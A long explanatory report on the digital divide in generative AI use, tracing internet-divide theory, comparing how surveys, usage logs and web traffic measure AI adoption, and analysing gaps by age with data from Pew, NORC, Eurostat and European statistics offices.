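# Generative AI and the digital divide by age, education and income

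## The internet digital divide and its three levels

The digital divide is inequality in who has digital technology, who can use it well and who gains from it. The term dates from the 1990s, when the internet was spreading through rich countries, and researchers now ask whether generative AI is repeating the pattern. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) cites a ranking in which ChatGPT had become one of the five most visited websites in the world by 2025.

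There are good reasons to expect a smaller divide with generative AI than with the internet. Daepp and Counts (2024), in *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, point out that similar earlier technologies took decades or even centuries to spread, while anyone with a device and a stable connection could try many of the newest AI models within months of their development, at little or no cost. Chatbots also take instructions in ordinary language, so beginners have little to learn before they start. Early interest was still uneven. Daepp and Counts, who work at Microsoft, counted Bing searches for ChatGPT during the tool's first six months. The median rate was about 7.7 per 10,000 searches in the tenth of US counties with the most college graduates, against 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest. People who search for ChatGPT don't necessarily use it, but visits to AI tools were uneven too.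 Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, cite an estimate that low-income countries made less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Even people who accept such figures disagree about whether the gaps will close with time or last, as researchers did about the internet.

### How the access gap entered US policy

American telecommunications policy had long aimed at "universal service", meaning an affordable telephone in every household. In 1994 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, paid the Census Bureau to add questions about computers and modems to a national household survey. *Falling Through the Net* (1995), which presented the results, reported that only 4.5% of rural households with incomes below $10,000 had a computer. Its subtitle used the term information "have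 nots". The phrase "digital divide" was added to the title three years later in *Falling Through the Net II* (1998), which Vice President Al Gore had requested.

By 1997, computer ownership had risen in every group, but the gaps between groups had grown. Households earning $50,000 to $74,999 led those earning $10,000 to $14,999 by 38.2 percentage points in 1994 and by 47.7 points in 1997. Over the same period, the lead of White over Black households grew from 16.8 to 21.5 points. NTIA also wrote that ownership had grown most among minority groups, which can only be true in proportional terms, so the gap widened in percentage points but narrowed proportionally. NTIA's third *Falling Through the Net* report, which used data from December 1998, again found the divide widening for many groups, although the gap between Black and White families had narrowed considerably in a year among households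 earning $75,000 or more.

Researchers now call unequal access to a technology and unequal adoption of it the first-level divide. The starkest example in the 1997 data was education. Among Americans with a college degree, 38.4% had online access at home, compared with 1.8% of those without any high school education.

### From access to skill and use

Sociologists soon argued that counting who was online would become less and less informative. In *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) compared the internet with schooling. When few children finished high school, researchers counted who finished; once most did, they studied differences among pupils, such as who got into college-preparatory classes. DiMaggio and Hargittai listed five ways in which people already online could differ: the quality of their equipment, their freedom to use it when and how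 they wished, their skill, the help available to them, and their purposes. They predicted that, in the long run, more educated people would be more likely to use the internet to build skills, income or civic influence, which later writers call capital-enhancing use, than for entertainment.

Early evidence on what people used the internet for did not fit this prediction well. Lower-income and less-educated Americans who were online were more likely than wealthy users to look for jobs there, and NTIA had already found in its first survey that low-income and minority households with computers were keen users of online courses and job advertisements. DiMaggio and Hargittai considered this encouraging but warned that the first people in a group to go online may differ from those who follow.

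Skill was easier to test directly. In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) asked a random sample of 54 internet users from a suburban New Jersey county to find five things online, with no time limit: local cultural events, music to listen to, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art made by children. Music and tax forms were each found by 94% of participants, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Half of the participants (27) found all five, and their times ranged from two and a half minutes to about 30. All of the participants had internet access, but some could use it much more effectively than others.

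Younger users did better, with participants in their twenties finishing 4.7 tasks on average and those in their sixties 3.75. Men and women did not differ significantly. The pattern by education was unclear, since people without a college degree did better than those whose highest qualification was a college degree, probably because they were younger. The sample was small, came from one of the richest counties in the United States and included only three people over 70, so the study is better evidence that skill varies than of how it varies across a whole population. Hargittai's term "second-level divide" is still used, and now covers unequal skill, frequency and purpose of use among people who have access.

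In the Netherlands, Jan van Dijk had reached a similar view. He argued that people meet four barriers in succession: a lack of interest or confidence, the lack of a computer and connection, a lack of skill, and a lack of worthwhile opportunities for use. As a technology spreads, the main barriers shift from the first two to the last two. Van Dijk and Hacker's *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon* (2003) supported this with a 1998 Dutch survey, in which 69% of computer users with low education had few or no digital skills, compared with 27% of highly educated users. Household income was the strongest predictor of who owned the equipment, but it predicted skill and use weakly or not at all. With other traits held constant, age and gender predicted skill better than education did, which agrees with Hargittai's finding on age but not with hers on gender. In 2005 van Dijk named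 the process the "deepening divide". According to the overview article *Digital Divide*, he argued that the real problems of digital inequality begin once people build the technology into daily life.

### Outcomes

Two people who use the internet equally often and equally well may still get different results from it. *The third-level digital divide* (Van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) examines these tangible results. It found that the internet remained more beneficial for people of higher social status, and that their advantage lay in what they achieved online, not in how extensively they used it. Helsper's university, the London School of Economics, reported when it announced the study (2016) that disabled, retired and unemployed people and those caring for others received the fewest benefits overall. It also reported that men, particularly those aged 16 to 35, were more likely than women to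 find a partner through online dating.

The third-level divide is unequal benefit or harm from using a technology. Daepp and Slaughter trace the term to a 2011 paper by Wei and colleagues. This level matters most to anyone worried about inequality. It is also the hardest to establish, because people with money, schooling and contacts tend to get more out of most things, and a survey cannot easily separate what the internet added from what they would have had without it. Some researchers now argue that AI adds another level, but others dispute this.

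### The knowledge gap

The idea that a new source of information might help the well-informed most is older than the internet. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis: as the mass media put more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to take it in faster than people of lower status, which widens the gap in knowledge. They used education as a stand-in for status, and did not claim that less educated people learn nothing or lose what they know. The hypothesis was limited mainly to public affairs and science news, leaving out subjects such as sport and gardening, which have their own followers.

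Their reasons carry over easily to the internet. Educated people read better, already know something about the topic, know more people to discuss it with, and seek out more information about it. The news media of the time, especially newspapers, also catered to them.

Tichenor and colleagues drew their most vivid evidence from polls asking whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80%, while among those with only a grade-school education it reached just 38%. Tichenor and colleagues took this belief as a sign of knowledge, and they did not measure how much coverage anyone had seen. They left open whether a gap might close if publicity stayed intense long enough. Van Dijk and Hacker acknowledge that later tests of the hypothesis were inconclusive, but they thought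 it might fare better with computers. They predicted a "usage gap", in which some people would use advanced applications for work and study while others used simple ones, largely for entertainment.

### Normalization and stratification

In her 2001 book *Digital Divide*, the political scientist Pippa Norris contrasted two forecasts of what happens to social gaps as a technology spreads. Under normalization, early adopters get a head start, but demand among them eventually slows, prices fall and the remaining groups catch up. Under stratification, the groups that already have more resources and better connections keep their lead. In the chapter *Understanding the Digital Divide*, Norris also described sceptics, who expected technologies to adapt to the existing social order and thought both the hopes and the fears were exaggerated.

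The two forecasts are hard to tell apart midway through adoption. If two groups follow the same S-shaped adoption curve, one four years behind the other, 12% of the leading group and 2% of the lagging group might use the technology early on, 73% and 27% in the middle, and 99% and 95% near the end. The point gap (one rate minus the other) grows from 10 to 46, then shrinks to 4, while the ratio gap (one rate divided by the other) falls throughout, from about 6 to just over 1. Normalization therefore predicts a point gap that grows in the middle years, so the widening that NTIA recorded between 1994 and 1997 fits either forecast. Evidence of stratification would appear later, if the lagging group levelled off well below the leading group.

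DiMaggio and Hargittai gave a reason to expect gaps in access to close. The first users are well-paid, highly educated city dwellers with office jobs. Few people have all these advantages, so growth soon has to come from people with only some of them, who bring the technology to relatives and friends with fewer still. For example, a rural Hispanic office worker who learns to use the internet at her job can teach family members who do not work in offices.

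Van Dijk and Hacker accepted that saturation would close much of the gap in possession, since groups near 100% cannot rise much further, but argued that this would not end the digital divide. The product keeps changing, they argued, so late adopters of one version may be behind on the next. By 2000, high-speed internet access already differed by income and education, though less than access of any kind did. They also held that information is a "positional good", worth more to whoever gets it first, so a relative lead matters even when everyone is improving. They expected some gaps to close while those in skill and use grew, but admitted that they did not yet have the data over time to prove it.

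### What became of the access gap

Internet access in rich countries has mostly spread as the normalization hypothesis predicted. Figures collected by DiMaggio and Hargittai show that the share of United States households online rose from 11% in 1994 to 26.2% at the end of 1998, and reached 41.5% within the next two years. Surveys in 1998 and 2000 found that newcomers had lower incomes and less education than people who had been online longer. By 2000, American women were as likely as men to have computers and internet access and spent as much time using them, while women in the European Union were still catching up. A quarter of a century later, Savoldi and colleagues consider physical access too crude a category for studying chatbots in Western countries, because so many people there are online. They look instead at who is willing to adopt them.

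Skills have not evened out as much. Savoldi and colleagues ran their survey in Italy, which ranks 23rd of the 27 European Union countries for basic digital skills. They cite national figures from 2020 in which about half of Italian men felt at ease with digital technology, compared with 15% of women.

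## How differences in AI use are measured

Recent estimates of the share of people in the United States who use AI range from under a third to nearly two thirds. The highest, 62% in May 2026, comes from the tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, calculated 57% from a Census Bureau survey of June 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. The lowest, 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64, comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and is based on usage logs, the records a company keeps of how people use its products.

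Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts as use.

| Source | What counts as use | Period | Population | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Respondent uses generative AI at work or in personal life | Not stated in the lab's summary | Individuals in the US, May 2026 | 62% |
| Ford and Ford, from Census data | Anyone in the household used an AI tool | Past two months | 7,209 adults, June 2025 | 57% |
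| Pew Research Center | Respondent "ever" uses an AI chatbot | No limit | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 49% |
| Microsoft | Person used a generative AI product, estimated from logs | January to March 2026 | Ages 15 to 64 | 31.3% |

### Three survey estimates

Pew asked whether people ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". This counts people who open ChatGPT only every few months, and 31% of the users Pew found used a chatbot less often than several times a week. The question also leaves out AI inside other products, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew asked about those separately, and 60% of adults said they read them, while another 10% were unsure. If reading those summaries counted as using AI, Pew's figure would be at least 60%.

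The question wording has also changed. In August 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said they had. Someone who tried one once and gave up would count as a user in 2024 but probably not in 2026, so the rise from 33% to 49% may understate the growth in use.

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which is a much better method than letting volunteers sign up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited then joined, 40% of joiners were still active and 87% of the members sampled answered this survey, for a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, ethnicity and, usefully for this subject, frequency of internet use. Even after weighting, the results may be skewed if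 people who agree to fill in online surveys are keener on technology than others of the same age and schooling.

Pew's margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample, but 4.3 for adults under 30 and 5.6 for Asian adults, whose figures represent English speakers only. A difference between two groups is less certain than either group's own rate. The margin on the difference between men and women is about 3 points, so their rates of 50% and 47% are not enough to establish a gap.

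The Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey asked about AI use by anyone in the household. Respondents marked any of seven purposes for which someone at home had used AI, including schoolwork and AI built into another product, or marked that nobody had used it. A grandmother whose grandson does his homework with ChatGPT counts as living in a household that uses AI. Household figures can therefore be much higher than individual ones. If two adults each have a 35% chance of using AI and their habits are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 58%. The gap is smaller for real couples because they tend to resemble each other.

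A household question also blurs the gaps between groups. Older people who live with younger users count as users themselves, so the measured age gap is probably smaller than the gap between individuals. The measured gap between men and women should be smaller still, because a husband and wife describe the same home. But Ford and Ford found that 61.1% of men and 53.1% of women reported use. Some of that gap may come from people who live alone, but it also suggests that many respondents answered for themselves or did not know whether others in the house used AI.

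Before weighting, the Census figure was 63.3%, so households that use AI were over-represented among respondents. Ford and Ford also cite a survey by the research organisation NORC in which 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. That matches the weighted Census figure, but only weakly confirms it because the surveys asked different questions.

Stanford's tracker combines several surveys with different samples, populations and wording, and the lab's summary does not identify which one produced the 62%. That figure covers any generative AI, a wider category than the chatbots in Pew's survey, and is three months newer. The lab warns that people report only what they recognise as generative AI, so self-reports may miss AI inside other products, such as spell checkers and autocomplete. Among the tracker's sources, Hartley and colleagues found that use at work had decreased,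 while Gallup and a separate study by Bick, Blandin and Deming found increases towards 50%.

### Usage logs and web traffic

Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the data its software automatically sends back to the company. It removes identities, totals the records by country, and adjusts the totals for the market shares of operating systems and devices, for internet access and for population. These adjustments are the weak point because Microsoft has to infer use on devices it has little data from, which presumably include many phones. The estimate will be wrong if people who own those devices use AI more or less than others do.

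Microsoft's figure is far below Pew's 49%, even though both describe the first quarter of 2026. Excluding people over 64, who use chatbots least, as Microsoft does, would raise Pew's figure to roughly 56% and widen the gap. Occasional use may explain part of the gap. In Pew's data, 34% of adults use a chatbot at least several times a week, which is close to Microsoft's figure, though the two may not be counting the same people. Microsoft may also be missing use on phones, and people who answer surveys may be unusually keen on chatbots. How much each of these contributes is unclear.

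In a newer wave of Microsoft's data, 33.0% of the US working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That share had risen by 1.7 points, while the country's rank had stayed at 21st, so the headline of the trade publication MediaPost's story on the same release, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), fits the rank but not the share.

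Each source is more useful for tracking change over time than for estimating how many people use AI at a given time. Microsoft's US series began 2025 at 26.3% (*Global AI Adoption in 2025*, 2026) and has risen in every wave since. Federal Reserve economists who reviewed the wider evidence also concluded that use is growing rapidly among consumers (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). But comparing the Census figure for June 2025 with Pew's for February 2026 would wrongly suggest that AI use had fallen.

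Logs avoid faulty memory, but they rarely contain a person's education or income. Analysts studying those traits with logs have to compare places, and Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduced estimates by state and county. Daepp and Counts did something similar with Bing searches. But a county with many graduates may have high use partly because its non-graduates use AI more than non-graduates elsewhere. County figures alone cannot separate graduates' use from non-graduates' use, so studies of individual differences need surveys.

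AI use can also be estimated from web traffic. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides the estimated number of different visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by each country's population. By this measure, average use in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. The method gives monthly figures, but it leaves out AI inside other software, depends on one company's estimates of traffic, and is less reliable for small countries. It puts Singapore at 63% in January 2026, almost exactly Microsoft's figure for that quarter. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the OECD divides by the whole population and Microsoft only by people aged 15 to 64.

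### Surveys across countries

In 2025, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. This question is stricter than Pew's because it excludes people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. Leaving out people over 74, who are among the least likely to use AI, raises the overall rate and probably narrows the age gap. Because the question is the same across member states, the survey is better for comparing European countries than separate national polls. Its main weakness, like that of the other surveys, is that people may not recall or recognise their use. The OECD also considers such surveys limited in the places and years they cover and hard to adjust as the technology changes.

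In January 2026 the OECD published a compilation of figures on AI use by individuals and firms in its member countries. For individuals, it reported gaps of 53.6 percentage points by age, around 21 by education and by income, and 4.2 by gender. These are averages across countries, so a gap may be much wider or reversed in some of them. The compilation also carries over any differences in wording and timing between its source surveys.

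The size of a gap also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. Pew sorts families into three income tiers and finds a gap of 25 points between the top and the bottom, while Ford and Ford use seven brackets and find 37. Part of the difference reflects the household question, but narrower brackets at the top and bottom will usually produce a larger gap. The OECD's gaps of 53.6 points for age and 21 for education therefore do not show by themselves that age matters two and a half times as much.

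### Point gap, ratio gap and odds ratio

Even when everyone accepts the same rates, there are several ways to express the distance between them. Suppose a technology spreads through two groups, one ahead of the other:

| Stage | Lagging group | Leading group | Point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 20% | 15 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Late | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.09 | 5.4 |

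The odds ratio converts each group's rate into odds, then divides one group's odds by the other's. A group's odds are its share of users divided by its share of non-users. In the middle stage, the leading group's odds are 80/20, or 4, and the lagging group's are 50/50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 4.

Between the early and middle stages, the point gap doubles while the ratio gap falls by more than half, so a report could correctly describe the gap as widening or closing, depending on the measure. Between the middle and late stages, the point gap and the ratio gap both shrink, but the odds ratio grows.

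The ratio gap has to shrink eventually, because no group can pass 100%. The gap grows if one counts non-users instead. The lagging group has 1.2 times as many non-users as the leading group early on, 2.5 times as many in the middle and 5 times as many at the end. Multiplying the ratio of users by the ratio of non-users gives the odds ratio (1.6 × 2.5 = 4 in the middle stage), so the odds ratio is the same size whether one counts use or non-use.

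On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, a group's odds grow by the same percentage every year. If two groups follow the same curve a few years apart, the odds ratio between them therefore stays constant, even though the point gap rises and then falls. A falling odds ratio is a sign that the lagging group is catching up, and a rising one that it is dropping further behind. But the odds ratio is easy to misread. In the middle stage it is 4, yet people in the leading group are only 1.6 times as likely to be users. It is also unstable when rates are close to 0% or 100%. If the leading group's final rate were 97% instead of 98%, the odds ratio would be 3.6 instead of 5.4, and a one-point change is well within the error of most surveys.

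The gap in percentage points is the most relevant measure for a government planning how many people to reach, because it converts directly into numbers of people. The choice of measure already affects how people describe AI use around the world. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, was growing more than twice as fast as in the Global South, because the North gained 2.8 points in a period when the South gained 1.3. Relative to their starting levels, the North grew by about 11% and the South by 9%. From early 2025 to early 2026, the gap between them widened from 9.8 to 12.1 points, while the ratio of North to South adoption hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.79.

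### Raw and adjusted differences

A raw difference compares AI use in two groups without accounting for their other traits. Graduates also tend to earn more, so a raw gap by education is partly a gap by income. Researchers try to separate such traits with a statistical model that predicts use from all of them at once. The adjusted difference is the gap that remains between two groups when the model holds the other recorded traits constant.

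Ford and Ford used a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. To adjust the gap between men and women, they predicted each respondent's chance of using AI twice, once as a man and once as a woman, keeping age, education, income, ethnicity, remote work and type of area the same, and averaged the difference. Adjusting shrinks this gap from 8 points to 5, and the gap between people with a graduate degree and people who never went to college from 38 points to 26.

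Adjusting can also enlarge a gap. Respondents in their thirties were 8 points less likely to report use than those aged 18 to 29, but 15 points less likely after adjustment. This is probably because people in their thirties have more schooling and higher incomes, which partly offset the effect of age in the raw figures.

The raw gap in AI use shows how far people without degrees are behind those with them. The adjusted gap, which holds income and remote work constant, is more useful for asking whether education matters among people with similar incomes and working arrangements. But a degree often leads to a better-paid job that people can do from home. If people pick up AI in such jobs, the adjustment removes part of education's effect.

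Adjustment also cannot account for traits that nobody recorded. Ford and Ford had no data on occupation or whether an employer provides AI tools, and either could explain some of the remaining gap by education. Gottfried and colleagues report that Asian Americans still use chatbots more after accounting for gender, age, income and education, but this does not show that ethnicity is the cause, because the type of job could matter here too. No amount of adjustment can show whether a person would start using AI after earning a degree or getting a raise.

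Ford and Ford conclude from their models that the AI divide is a problem of human capital (skills and education), not access. But their data are weak evidence on access because an online survey reaches few people without an internet connection.

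## Differences by age

The OECD found a gap of 53.6 percentage points in generative AI use between the youngest and oldest adults in its member countries in 2025. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026), using the same database, reported that 14% of people aged 55 to 75 used generative AI. The youngest group's rate must therefore have been about 68%, nearly five times as high.

The age gap in generative AI use is wider when the oldest group starts at a later age. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74, a gap of 57 points. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* compares the young with everyone aged 16 to 74, at 63.8% against 32.7%. This gap is smaller partly because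 the second figure includes the young. Even by this measure, the gap can be large. In Greece, 83.5% of young people used generative AI, the highest share in the EU according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026). Greece is not among the four EU countries with the highest overall rates, so its young people must lead the national average by at least 37 points.

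In the United States, chatbot use stays high until about age 50, then falls. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. People aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use one daily (34%) as those under 30 (31%), but only 7% of those 65 and over did.

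The age gap also depends on what counts as AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 72% of under-30s and 38% of people 65 and over read AI search summaries. Under-30s were about twice as likely as the older group to read the summaries, but nearly three times as likely to use a chatbot. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked about personal use of any kind of AI and found an even smaller gap, with 73% of under-30s and 50% of people 60 and over using it in November 2025.

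### Trends in the age gap

Several organizations have now surveyed people about AI more than once. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* covers four years. Two national statistics offices published their second sets of results in November 2026. Latvia's are in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026), which covers only internet users, and Finland's are in Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026). The table shows the youngest and oldest groups in each survey.

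| Survey | Date | Youngest | Oldest | Point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, ChatGPT, ages 18–29 and 65+ | 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 12 |
| | 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 12 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| NORC, personal AI use, ages 18–29 and 60+ | April 2025 | 54% | 36% | 18 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | November 2025 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
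| Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, Latvia, ages 16–24 and 65–74 | 2025 | 72.7% | 5.7% | 67 | 12.8 | 44 |
| | 2026 | 91.3% | 18.4% | 73 | 5.0 | 47 |
| Tilastokeskus, Finland, ages 16–24 and 75–89 | 2025 | 67% | 4% | 63 | 17 | 49 |
| | 2026 | 85% | about 11% | 74 | about 8 | about 46 |

The gap between younger and older people widened in percentage points in all four surveys, though in Pew's it narrowed again in 2026. The ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's fell in every survey except NORC's, where it hardly changed. The odds ratio changed little in Latvia and Finland, or in Pew's data up to 2025, after allowing for rounding, which has a large effect when the older group's rate is about 5%. This is consistent with older people following the same adoption curve as younger people, some years behind. In Pew's data, 37% of people aged 50 to 64 used ChatGPT in 2026, a level that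 under-30s passed between 2023 and 2024, so the older group was two to three years behind.

Older Americans appear to have started catching up in Pew's 2026 figures. Use among people 65 and over almost doubled in a year, while use among under-30s rose by only three points. Pew's stricter question wording that year can't explain the rise among older people, but it may have lowered the figure for under-30s. On Pew's broader question about any chatbot, the gap between the two groups was 43 points in both 2024 and 2026, but the ratio of their usage rates fell from 4.6 to 2.9.

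NORC's figures put the age gap at 18 points in April 2025, 26 in August and 23 in November. NORC describes the gap as narrowing, but it was wider in November than in April, and the fall since August is too small to mean much in a survey of about 1,100 adults split into four age bands. An earlier edition, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), reported that personal use grew fastest among under-30s, by 16 points in four months, compared with 8 for people 60 and over. The Brussels Times had no basis for "widening" in its headline, because Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025 and so had no earlier gap to compare.

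Norway, which had the highest rate of AI use in Europe in 2025, may show how use will change elsewhere. NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports a further rise from 54% to 69% of people aged 16 to 79. Nine in ten of those aged 16 to 24 now use AI, so their rate can't rise much further. Teknisk Ukeblad's *SSB* reports that use rose most among people aged 75 to 79, by 23 points, so they gained on every younger group. This pattern is expected late in an S-shaped adoption curve, though so narrow an age band probably contains few respondents. Denmark is at an earlier stage. Danmarks Statistik's *Fordobling i andelen der bruger AI ugentligt* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2025 weekly use rose from 34% to 66% among people aged 16 to 24 and quadrupled to 11% among those 75 and over, which widened the gap by more than 20 points.

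### Age, generation and status

There are three possible reasons a 70-year-old might be less likely to use AI than a 20-year-old. Age itself may matter, if people become less inclined to take up new tools as they get older. Generation may matter, if people keep the habits they formed when young, since those born in the 1950s formed theirs before home computers. Being a student or worker may also matter, because schools and workplaces give people reasons to use AI and most 70-year-olds have left both.

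A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and generation, because everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born around 1956. Researchers would need to track the same people, or samples of people born in the same years, as they age. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody has enough data yet. Even then, researchers would have to make an assumption about how much AI use was rising across all ages. The effect of being a student, worker or retiree is easier to test, by comparing students with workers of the same age, or retired people in their sixties with those still working.

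The published figures by status don't make that comparison, but they allow a rough estimate of how much status could explain. The OECD reports that three-quarters of students used generative AI in 2025, compared with 41.1% of employed people, 36.7% of unemployed people and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people. If two-thirds of the youngest group were students and the rest had jobs, while half of the oldest group had jobs and the rest were retired or inactive, differences in status alone would put AI use at about 64% among the young and 27% among the old. That gap of 37 points is smaller than the actual gap of 53.6 points. The calculation probably overstates the effect of status, because students' high rate is partly due to their youth and retired people's low rate is partly due to their age.

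Having a job seems to matter less than the low figure for retired people suggests. Unemployed people are only a few points behind employed people in the OECD figures, and also in Latvia, where Centrālā statistikas pārvalde found rates of 57.2% for unemployed people and 62.6% for employed people. Age differences also exist among people with jobs. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of employed Americans aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for work, compared with 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those 65 and over. Older workers may do different kinds of jobs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of age either. The age difference in the Census data also remains after adjusting for education, income and remote work.

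Young Europeans use generative AI more than Europeans overall partly because many of them are studying. According to Eurostat figures reported by Cyprus Mail, 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 used it for formal education, against 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74. Professional use was nearly equal, at 15.8% and 15.1%, which Eurostat attributed to the many young people who have not yet started work. But 44.2% of the young used it privately, against 25.1% of everyone, so schoolwork does not explain the whole difference. Studying explains even less in the United States, where 61% of people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots and few people in their thirties and forties are students.

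Generation may not fully explain the differences by age. Americans who are now 50 to 64 were about 19 to 33 in 1995, when the internet was reaching the public, and many of them adopted it early. They still trail people in their thirties and forties in chatbot use by 19 percentage points. Being young when one new technology arrives may not make people quick to adopt the next one when they are older.

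### What generational replacement would do

If the age gap in AI use were entirely a difference between generations, it would nearly close as older people died, even if nobody changed their habits. Under Pew's 2026 rates, 66% of people under 30 use chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and the gap between under-30s and people 65 and over is 43 points. In 15 years, the people now aged 50 to 64 will be 65 to 79. If 42% of them still used chatbots, and 66% of the under-30s of that time did, the gap would be about 24 points. In 35 years, when people now aged 30 to 49 are 65 to 84, it would be about five points. If the gap were instead entirely an effect of age, each generation would use AI less as it grew older, and the gap would not narrow at all as younger generations replaced older ones.

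Generational replacement would not help people who are old now. When a 64-year-old who uses AI turns 65, average use among people 65 and over rises, but a 75-year-old who doesn't use AI gains nothing. If a government waits for the gap to close by itself, the measured gap can shrink while older people who don't use AI die without having been helped.

So far, older people have been adopting AI much faster than generational replacement could explain. Between 2023 and 2026, ChatGPT use among Americans 65 and over rose from 4% to 19%. If a fifth of the group had turned 65 since 2023 and used ChatGPT at the 37% rate of people aged 50 to 64, the rate among the other four-fifths would still have to be 14% or 15% for the average to reach 19%. On those assumptions, most of the growth must have come from people who were already 65 or over in 2023.

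### Opinions of AI by age

Young adults use AI the most and are also the most likely to expect harm from it. Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years, and 48% of under-30s expected AI to affect society negatively, while 14% expected a positive effect. Among people 65 and over, 35% expected a negative effect and 21% were unsure. Under-30s were also more likely to expect a negative effect on their own lives, at 37% compared with 28% of the oldest group.

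In the U.S., people 65 and over are slightly more likely than under-30s to be concerned about AI in general, but less likely to expect it to reduce jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 59% of people 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group, compared with 55% of under-30s. Concern among under-30s had risen from 39% in 2024, while it had not changed among the oldest group. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, 63% expected this.

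Individuals who use AI more tend to think better of it. NORC found that 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Yet young people, who have the highest rate of use, are the most pessimistic age group in Pew's survey. Their experience with chatbots may be part of the reason. Among chatbot users under 30, about 38% think that chatbots help their creativity and 30% that they hurt it, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while among users 65 and over the shares are about 43% and 9%. Many young people also use chatbots while disapproving of some of their uses. A fifth of under-30s have turned to one for emotional support or advice, and about half, according to Pew Research Center, think that chatbots hurt people who use them to cope with loneliness.

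Low use among older people therefore can't simply reflect a worse opinion of AI. Uncertainty and unfamiliarity distinguish them more, and are discussed with the other reasons for non-use.

### When lower use is a disadvantage

Using AI less is a disadvantage only if people miss something worth having. Older people would seem to have most to gain from using it for health, since they have more illnesses and test results to understand. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 44% of under-30s used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, compared with 17% of people 65 and over. A fifth of all adults used them to understand lab results, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful.

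Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that their health improved, and people who find chatbots unhelpful tend to stop using them. In another Pew survey, which Healthcare Dive reported, 23% of people who got health information from AI considered it not too accurate or not at all accurate. In the same survey, uninsured Americans used AI for health more often than insured ones, even after accounting for age and income. Some people may use a chatbot in place of a doctor they cannot afford. Almost all Americans over 65 have public health insurance through Medicare, so they have less need to do this. Older people who don't use chatbots for health probably lose some convenience and understanding of their own care, but there is no good evidence yet that their health suffers.

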